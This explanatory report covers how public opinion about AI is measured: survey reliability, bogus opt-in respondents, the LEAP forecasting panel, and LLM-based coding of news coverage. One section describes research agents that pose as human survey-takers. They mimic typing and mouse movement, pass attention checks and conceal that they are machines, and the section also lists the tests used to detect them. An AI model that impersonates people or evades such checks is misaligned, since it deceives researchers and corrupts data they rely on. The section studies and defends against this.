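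Asking the same people twice shows how firmly they hold their views. For four questions that Annenberg asked twice, the correlations between first and second answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. The correlation for AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, so one set of answers accounts for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the other.

Over those four months, opinions about the next decade were almost as stable as reports of how often people used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Some people had presumably begun to use AI more or less in that time, so low stability is weak evidence that people have no real opinion.

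Unsure respondents add to the problem. Although 1,241 people took both surveys, the correlation for AI's impact covers only 1,089 of them, probably because the other 12% gave no opinion at least once. Random errors partly cancel out in a national average, so it can be informative even when many individual answers are not. They cancel out less in averages for small groups, such as independents under 30.

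### Agreement and online samples across countries

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) warns that agree-or-disagree questions, the kind Ipsos uses in its international survey, suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer positively when one has no opinion or finds the question confusing. If this tendency is more common in some countries, it could create differences between countries that have nothing to do with AI.

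Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, which allows a partial check on the effect of a habit of agreeing. If the habit adds the same amount to both figures, subtracting one from the other removes it. In the 2026 results, excitement exceeds nervousness by 12 points in the Asia-Pacific region, while nervousness exceeds excitement by 36 points in North America, a contrast that such a habit cannot explain.

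The same check isn't possible for the statement that AI will profoundly change daily life within three to five years, because Ipsos doesn't pair it with an opposite statement. Part of the very high agreement in Southeast Asia could therefore come from the question format.

Online samples are another problem in poorer countries. In the University of Melbourne's survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI contrasts these figures with data on whole populations, in which AI use rises with national income.

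Both findings could be true, since employees are not the whole population. But a survey that mostly reaches educated people in cities would probably produce this mismatch. Such a survey might also overstate optimism about AI if people who use AI in those countries view it more favourably, as they do in the United States.

### People who fake their answers

In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The result received wide attention. The sample came from YouGov's panel, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. A month later, Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the same question, word for word, and found 3%. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults also opposed abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's.

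Pew attributes this to opt-in panel members who click through surveys as fast as possible to collect the reward. They tend to answer "yes", and they often claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly to qualify for more surveys. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Such respondents distort estimates of rare opinions far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose that 7% of a sample answers "yes" to everything. An opinion that 3% of genuine respondents hold will then appear to have 10% support, more than three times the true figure, while an opinion that 52% hold will rise only to 55%. Pew Research Center therefore accepts, in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls when they measure the views of all adults on a broad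 topic.

An opt-in poll is therefore a reasonable source for whether most adults are worried about AI, but a poor one for unusual beliefs or the views of young adults. The CBS News poll, which used YouGov's opt-in panel, found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Quinnipiac, which telephones a random sample, found the youngest adults the most pessimistic. False respondents may explain part of the difference, though the polls also used different questions.

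Removing these respondents is difficult. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 people who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. One method was to ask about things that practically nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said "yes" to at least one of four such questions. Removing those who did reduced the share of the weighted sample that had answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%.

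A commercial screening service reduced that figure to 2%, but flagged nearly half the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised the figure to 12%. People who refused to give their details were more honest than those who agreed, so the method discarded many good answers. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) also warns that overly strict exclusion rules can distort findings.

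Probability panels largely avoid this kind of fraud because people cannot sign themselves up, but most of those invited do not take part. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its June survey, counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. If people who distrust technology are less willing to join a mostly online panel, weighting may not fully correct for that.

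### AI agents that answer surveys

AI can now fake survey answers more convincingly than careless people do. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each run began with an invented person with a set age, sex, income, education and party. The program recorded its answers to keep later ones consistent, and it imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

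Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks, questions designed to catch people who are not reading. He ran each one 300 times, and the program failed only 10 of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. Researchers also try to catch AI with tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these.

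Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents each.

Fake respondents are less likely to reverse the result of a poll on AI because the margins are larger. If an opt-in poll of 1,500 people found negative views ahead by 15 points, as the October poll did, reversing that lead would take more than 225 additional fake respondents, all giving the positive answer. Far fewer could still produce a false change of two or three points from one year to the next.

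Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing attention checks does not show that an AI agent could get into a survey company's panel and stay there, because companies such as Prolific also check identities, devices and behaviour over many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot repeat the test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. Westwood showed what an AI agent could do once it had reached a survey, but did not establish how many were already doing so.

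The best estimate so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on several AI agents. Some tests were useless because neither people nor agents failed them, and others because too many people did. Five worked well, including hidden instructions that only a machine would read and checks for unusual typing patterns. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions did.

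Zhang and colleagues then ran these five tests on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five others, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate is not clearly different from the rate among real people. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers, so these rates are not exact counts of AI agents.

The tests never detected an agent whose designer knew all of them in advance. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and it cost $6.23 to run and earned $1. At that cost it can't make money from surveys, but someone willing to pay could still use it to influence a poll.

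Prolific's own study found less contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Still, both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst, and Zhang and colleagues also found a low rate on Prolific. This is somewhat reassuring about Jones's daily survey, which recruits its respondents on Prolific.

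People who use AI for help with their own answers are harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Such help matters most for surveys that ask people to explain their views in writing, because people have little reason to consult a chatbot when they only have to choose a number from one to seven, as in Jones's survey.

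Software that looks for AI-written text offers limited protection. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that it easily detects simple uses of AI, but does little better than chance when an agent imitates a particular person throughout a survey. Agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these improved detection. Asking respondents whether they are AI may also work in some cases. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to continue. But Westwood's program, which had instructions to appear human, never identified itself as a machine when he tested this.

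Probability panels have some protection against false respondents because cheating on them pays little. Pew Research Center's panellists take fewer than two surveys a month and receive about $11 for each, so a person who used AI to answer them all would earn about $22 a month. Pew calculates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in panels could in principle earn $30,000.

### When errors cancel out

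Many of these errors matter less for a trend than for a single result. If a question always overstates concern about AI by 5 points, it will show 45% when the truth is 40% and 55% when the truth is 50%, but the 10-point rise will be correct. A steady proportion of false respondents distorts the trend slightly. If 7% of a sample always gives the same answer, a true change of 10 points will appear as 9.3 points.

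Panel studies question the same people more than once, so each person's habits, such as a tendency to agree or to expect the worst, affect every answer and distort the measured change less. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres rose by 11.8 points between its two full samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among the people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a narrower interval from 9.0 to 16.1.

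Survey errors cancel out of a trend only if they stay the same from year to year. Pew's new wording after 2021 and the changing list of countries in the Ipsos survey may have changed the error. Even a constant error can distort claims about levels, such as that most Americans are concerned, and comparisons between groups that make different errors. If young respondents in a panel are more often fake than old ones, the panel can give a wrong age gap every year.

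AI-generated answers are a particular threat to the measurement of trends because they may become more common over time. Suppose support for AI among real people stays at 50%, while 80% of the fake answers are supportive. If the fake share of the sample grows from 2% to 12%, support will appear to rise from 51% to 54%.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that false respondents could make AI look more popular than it is. Respondents who failed their tests considered it more ethical to use AI to complete surveys than those who passed did. If such respondents also view AI more favourably in general, a growing number of them would raise the measured support for AI. That could not explain the fall in support that Jones has recorded since spring 2025, and might have hidden part of it.

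## Asking the public for numerical forecasts

In a Pew survey, 71% of Americans said AI will lead to fewer jobs. Some may have been picturing a slight decline and others mass unemployment, and the figure does not show how sure any of them were. A numerical forecast includes an outcome, a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that generative AI will assist with more than a fifth of American working hours in 2030. If researchers also say in advance which data will settle the question, they can later check how good the forecast was.

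A question that asks for a numerical forecast leaves respondents little room to express attitudes instead. A person who dreads AI companions can still estimate how many adults will use one every day. But most people have never made estimates like these. A bookkeeper may be certain that her clients will want a human, but never have thought about percentages of working hours. If a researcher asks for a percentage, she has to come up with one on the spot, and her answer may depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

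### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its three groups. The first is 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The second is 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics. The third is about 1,400 members of the American public. Roughly once a month, the institute sends participants a new survey of five or six questions. It plans to continue this panel study for at least three years and to repeat some questions.

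For the public group, the institute invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier studies through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid research, and had stuck with demanding projects lasting several weeks. The group was therefore not a random sample. Too few Republicans over 50 and people with only a high school education responded, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party.

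Even so, people who volunteer for weeks of forecasting probably know more about AI than most people, and they may like it more. In spring 2026, 42% of LEAP's public participants expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years. In Annenberg's summer survey, which used a probability sample, 18% expected a positive impact over 10 years. The questions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that LEAP's volunteers view AI more favourably than the general public does.

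LEAP uses three types of question. For an event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, such as the share of working hours that involve generative AI, they usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For some questions they give a single best guess. Each question comes with background reading, recent figures where they exist and, in most cases, the rules for settling it. The typical member of the public spends 29 minutes on a LEAP survey, whereas Pew aims for its surveys to take 10 to 15.

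LEAP therefore records what people forecast after some reading and thought, which may differ from what they believed beforehand. The reading can also influence their forecasts. Panelists who forecast AI's share of working hours read that the current share was 2%. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. If panelists had seen the midpoint of 4.1% instead, they might well have given higher forecasts.

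Murphy and colleagues also asked panelists to explain their forecasts, and members of the public wrote about 1.1 million words in the first three waves. Some participants may have asked a chatbot to help with the writing. If so, their forecasts could also have come from the chatbot.

### Where the public and the experts differ

In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, the public generally expected AI to advance and spread more slowly than the experts did. The last row of the table gives averages and the others give medians.

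| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| US adults using AI for companionship every day by 2040 | 30% | 20% |
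| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match that of electricity or the car | 63% | 43% |

Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%. The remaining 9% showed no detectable difference. The two groups gave similar forecasts for AI's use of electricity, and their forecasts for drug discovery diverged only in the long run.

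These differences are smaller than the disagreement within each group. If a random expert were paired with a random member of the public, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside. For working hours, the public's median of 10% falls within the middle half of expert forecasts, which runs from 9% to 30%.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

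The chapter highlights in the 2026 AI Index give the experts' forecast for working hours in 2030 as 80%, but the body of the chapter gives 18%, which matches LEAP's own paper. Stanford HAI sets the 80% beside the public's 10%, which suggests that experts expect eight times as much AI at work as the public does, when the true ratio is less than two.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used the top six levels of a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver had modelled on the one for earthquakes, so each level means a much larger impact than the one below. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided a total probability of 100% among the six levels. Multiplying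 each level by its probability and adding the results gives that panelist's expected level.

LEAP repeated the question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the changes among people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
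| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The public's rise is equivalent to moving 7 points, and the institute describes it as minimal. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

The public's forecast barely changed in a period when Gallup found more Americans expecting job losses and more thinking that AI does harm. Perhaps people changed their minds about what AI would do to them but not about how important it would be. The wording may also have affected the result, because LEAP asked about AI's "net impact", and a panelist who expected large benefits and equally large harms could reasonably have chosen a low level.

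The groups also differ over when AI will be able to do long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon" by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks the model can complete. LEAP asked when an AI would first succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

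For the end of 2026, however, the three groups gave almost the same forecast. The median horizon was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, and the public's medians put ten or eleven years between the two, so they imply one doubling every seven or eight years. The experts' medians imply a doubling roughly every three years, and the superforecasters' imply one in less than two years. Most members of the public probably had no such rate in mind and answered the two questions separately, and a date in the late 2030s may have felt far enough away.

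### Slower progress and worse effects

In LEAP, the public is more doubtful than experts about AI's progress and also more pessimistic about its effects. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, against 42% of the public. Nearly three-quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but fewer than half of the public agreed. Most experts (58.3%) also expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, while the public was divided, with 36.9% expecting improvement and 39% expecting decline.

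Experts shared the public's pessimism about relationships. Roughly two-thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful ones, compared with half of superforecasters.

Pew found the same contrast in 2024, when it asked identical questions of the public and of people who had presented or published work at AI conferences. According to Stanford HAI, 84% of these experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. The public was more likely to predict that AI would lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

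People can expect AI to progress slowly and still have bad effects. A chatbot no better than today's could weaken students' reasoning or give an employer an excuse to cut staff, while many of the benefits that experts predict, such as new medicines, depend on further advances. Someone who doubts those advances will therefore discount many of the benefits but few of the harms. Self-interest may also make experts more optimistic, since people who work on AI can expect to gain from it and have professional reasons to think it worthwhile.

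### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

A panelist gets the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when p = q. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy on this principle, although a prize is a weak incentive when nobody can settle the question until 2040.

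#### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Only one had been solved when the panelists answered. A second, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

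The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10%, 20% and 60%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was also about 20%. According to Stanford HAI, the public gave a higher probability than the experts for 2030, a rare case of the public expecting faster progress. *Wave 2* describes all the groups' forecasts as largely similar, so the difference was probably small.

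| Deadline | Experts' median | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", any forecast above 20% will score better than the experts' median. A forecast of 25%, for example, would score 0.56.

The question can resolve only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that someone has found a solution. Unless an AI found it alone, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have done it without AI.

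In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP, points out a further obstacle, which is that the Clay institute considers a problem solved only once mathematicians have generally accepted the proof and at least two years have passed since it appeared in a suitable publication.

On that reading, a proof from November 2026 cannot count before late 2028. The 2027 question would resolve as "no", and the experts' 10% forecast would score an excellent 0.01, even though AI had done the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. If the Clay institute announced sooner that the problem was solved, and LEAP accepted the announcement, the same forecast would score 0.81. The 2030 deadline leaves room for a two-year wait, but not for the seven years that passed between publication and award for the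 Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved.

The forecasts are therefore partly about how quickly a committee will act. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities also mentioned the rule. If members of the public were less likely to look it up, that alone could explain why they gave a higher figure than the experts. In that case, a better score would not show that they understood AI better.

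The forecasting website Metaculus has a stricter version of the question, in which an AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had contributed, which is too few to measure public opinion.

#### Task length and FrontierMath

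The forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Because the question concerns the longest horizon achieved by the end of 2026, the public's median of 3 hours was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' median would also be too low if any later model beat that record by 18 minutes or more.

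The public's median forecast was that AI would score 50% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and the experts' median was 75%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A model that can do this can almost certainly beat both medians on the easier tiers, four years early. If the final score on those tiers is 98%, the public's median will be 48 points too low and the experts' 23 points too low.

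The public expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than experts did, and so far the public's forecasts look less accurate, though experts also underestimated progress in mathematics. This is weak evidence that experts are better forecasters in general, because both questions are about AI's performance in tests, and a single year of fast progress makes everyone who expected slow progress look wrong. Forecasts about adoption, such as AI's share of working hours, could turn out differently, because companies and regulators may move much more slowly than the technology.

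### When a percentage is not a probability

One of LEAP's best-known results came from mistaking a predicted share of panelists for a probability. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outperform any human software engineer. LEAP then asked them to predict what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

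A share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 15% would choose it if it didn't. She should then expect 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, of panelists to choose "rapid", which is more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress.

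*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out this objection in November. One of LEAP's researchers replied there that asking about other panelists' judgements is useful because no official statistic will ever show which loosely described scenario came true, whereas the institute can count votes and pay people for predicting them. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected its paper and the launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the 23% as a share of panelists.

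Another objection in the post is that even the "slow" scenario involves a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. A panelist who expected AI to stagnate had no matching scenario, and the "slow" label may have made considerable progress seem like the least anyone could expect. The LEAP researcher replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

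Another difficulty is that estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a study the institute published in 2023, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of about 750,000, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

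Neither number is a reliable measure of what the public believes. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% to mean "a small chance". The examples in the other version could have lowered answers by suggesting that a sensible reply would be very small. Most respondents probably had a vague sense that extinction was unlikely and no number in mind until the researchers asked for one. Headlines that give the public's estimate of AI risk as a percentage deserve the same suspicion, at least when the percentage is small.

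This problem is less serious for forecasts in the middle of the scale, which make up most of LEAP. Experts can be sensitive to wording too. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, mentioned in the same forum discussion, the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question referred to "tasks" or "occupations". The LEAP researcher objected that the two words need not mean the same thing, so part of that difference may reflect a real distinction.

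### Economic forecasts and policy preferences

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided the scenario error by asking people directly for the probability of each scenario. The respondents were academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the general public. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

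The median respondent in every group, public and expert alike, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat more than the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run. Every group also expected only a small fall in the share of adults who have or want a job, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

Karger and colleagues then asked forecasters to assume that AI would progress rapidly. Under that assumption, economists expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Across the expert groups, forecasters attributed about half of the fall in the labour force to AI, or around 10 million jobs. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about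 how soon it would arrive.

Economists and the public differed much more on policy than on growth forecasts. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. The typical economist and the typical member of the public expect the same growth, so their forecasts cannot explain why they want different policies. Economists may doubt that a job guarantee would work, while the public may want protection against an outcome it considers unlikely but would find very hard to bear.

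## News archives and how their content is analysed

Most surveys about AI began after 2020, so researchers depend heavily on news archives to study what people expected from AI in earlier decades. An archive also covers every day of a period, which lets them compare the weeks before and after an event that pollsters did not anticipate.

Research on public attitudes to AI rarely analyses news articles, perhaps because they don't show what readers concluded. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 3.2% (about eight) analysed news. Its search terms, such as "public perception", would have missed much of the research on journalism. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of that kind.

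### From articles to a trend line

Researchers start by choosing which outlets to study, and this choice can determine much of the result. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted the news that most people see, so they took the most visited English-language sites and dropped those that require a subscription. That left 18, including the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, chose 12 large news organisations, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Only two outlets, both Indian, are on both lists.

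Researchers then search the archives by keyword. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched for the full term in English and German, but not for "AI" or its German equivalent "KI", because the abbreviations also matched things like authors' initials. They therefore missed any article that used only the abbreviation. If journalists now spell the term out less often than they used to, a long series built this way would understate the growth in coverage.

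Piper and Pearman searched for both forms and got 48,201 articles, some of them about the airline Air India. To remove the false matches, they labelled 100 articles by hand and used them to test four automatic rules, including one that counted mentions of AI and one that checked for a mention in the first five sentences. The best rule had a language model list an article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision (the share of selected articles that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant articles that are selected). The rule kept 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five.

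Duplicates are another problem, because websites republish the same story under new headlines. Of the 15,539 pages that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, 4,827 were complete or near copies of others, and another 4,525 did not mention AI in the article itself. Removing copies makes sense for a study of what journalists write, but a study of what readers see should arguably count a story once for each site that published it.

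AI wrote at least part of some articles in recent archives. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied detection software to more than 185,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and the software classed 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. These articles had fewer specific details and loftier language than the same reporters' earlier work. If loftier language reads as more favourable, the measured tone of coverage could become more favourable without any change in what journalists think.

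The remaining step is to label the articles, and methods differ in how they handle a sentence such as "AI helps doctors catch deadly cancers early". A word list, which counts positive and negative terms, may score it as negative because of "deadly" and "cancers". A topic model, which sorts texts by which words tend to occur together, would probably file it under health without indicating whether the news is good. A human coder sees that it favours AI, but coders are slow and sometimes disagree. A language model follows written instructions much as a coder would and can label thousands of articles in a day.

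Zai and colleagues analysed the same Swiss, German, British and American coverage from the two years up to November 2022 both by hand and with software. The software identified topics fairly reliably but often missed whether a speaker was for or against AI. It also overstated the role of politicians and understated that of journalists, because it counted people whom an article named but did not quote.

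Researchers need to check a language model against human labels each time the task changes. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4o in two studies to classify the harms that news articles attribute to AI. Its F1 score was 0.90 with the seven categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), but only 0.60 with the larger set in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

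### Recovering the true share

Once a researcher knows how often a classifier errs, she can correct for it. Suppose that a language model labels 10,000 articles about AI and calls 1,700 of them, or 17%, negative. She reads a sample and finds that the model catches 80% of the articles she considers negative (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others alone (its specificity). The reported share, p, then combines the negative articles that the model caught with the other articles that it flagged by mistake. If the true share is θ:

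p = 0.80 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for labels from language models:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%

Counting articles gives the same answer. If 1,000 of 10,000 articles are negative, the classifier correctly labels 800 of those as negative. It also labels 900 of the other 9,000 as negative, for a total of 1,700. A classifier that sounds fairly accurate has therefore overstated the negative share by 7 percentage points (17% instead of 10%), and more than half of the articles it labels negative are not negative.

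The size of the error depends on the true share of negative articles. With these error rates, the model overstates any share below a third and understates any share above it. If half of the articles were negative, the model's estimate would be 45%. The model also understates changes over time. A true rise from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 17% to 24%, or 7 points instead of 10.

Correcting a language model's labels can change a result substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), language models labelled 2,977 British police logs and found signs of substance misuse in 12.8%. A correction based on human review reduced the figure to 5.0%.

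The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. Suppose the researcher checked 100 articles, of which 90 were not negative, and found that the model had wrongly flagged 9 of those 90. By chance, her sample could easily have contained 6 or 12 such mistakes, and the formula would then have given 14% or 5.5% instead of 10%. When the feature of interest is rare, she has to check many articles without it to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) notes about online posts that break a platform's rules.

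That paper also warns that error rates can differ between items, which makes a single correction wrong. If they differ between years, they can distort a trend in AI coverage. Suppose the true share of negative articles stays at 10%, but the rate of false alarms rises from 10% to 15% because more articles discuss AI's "hallucinations" in a neutral way and the model labels them negative. The reported share would rise from 17% to 21.5%. To rule this out, researchers need human labels from every period and country they compare.

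### Choices that change the conclusion

Two researchers analysing the same articles can also reach different conclusions if they use different models or word their instructions differently. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

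The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% in some set-ups for identifying ideologies and frames. Studies that use models to analyse how newspapers frame AI are therefore among those at higher risk of wrong conclusions.

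More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so current models would probably do better than those of 2025. But a model's accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, compared with 21% for the type of task. The most important factor was how close a result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance, near which the error rate approached 70%. A large difference in coverage between two countries therefore deserves much more trust than one that is barely significant.

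The wording of the instructions explained less than 1% of the variation. Even so, by trying several models and a few rewordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real ones. A dishonest researcher can therefore try many combinations and report only the one that gives the result she wants. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and a set of instructions in advance and report every combination they tried.

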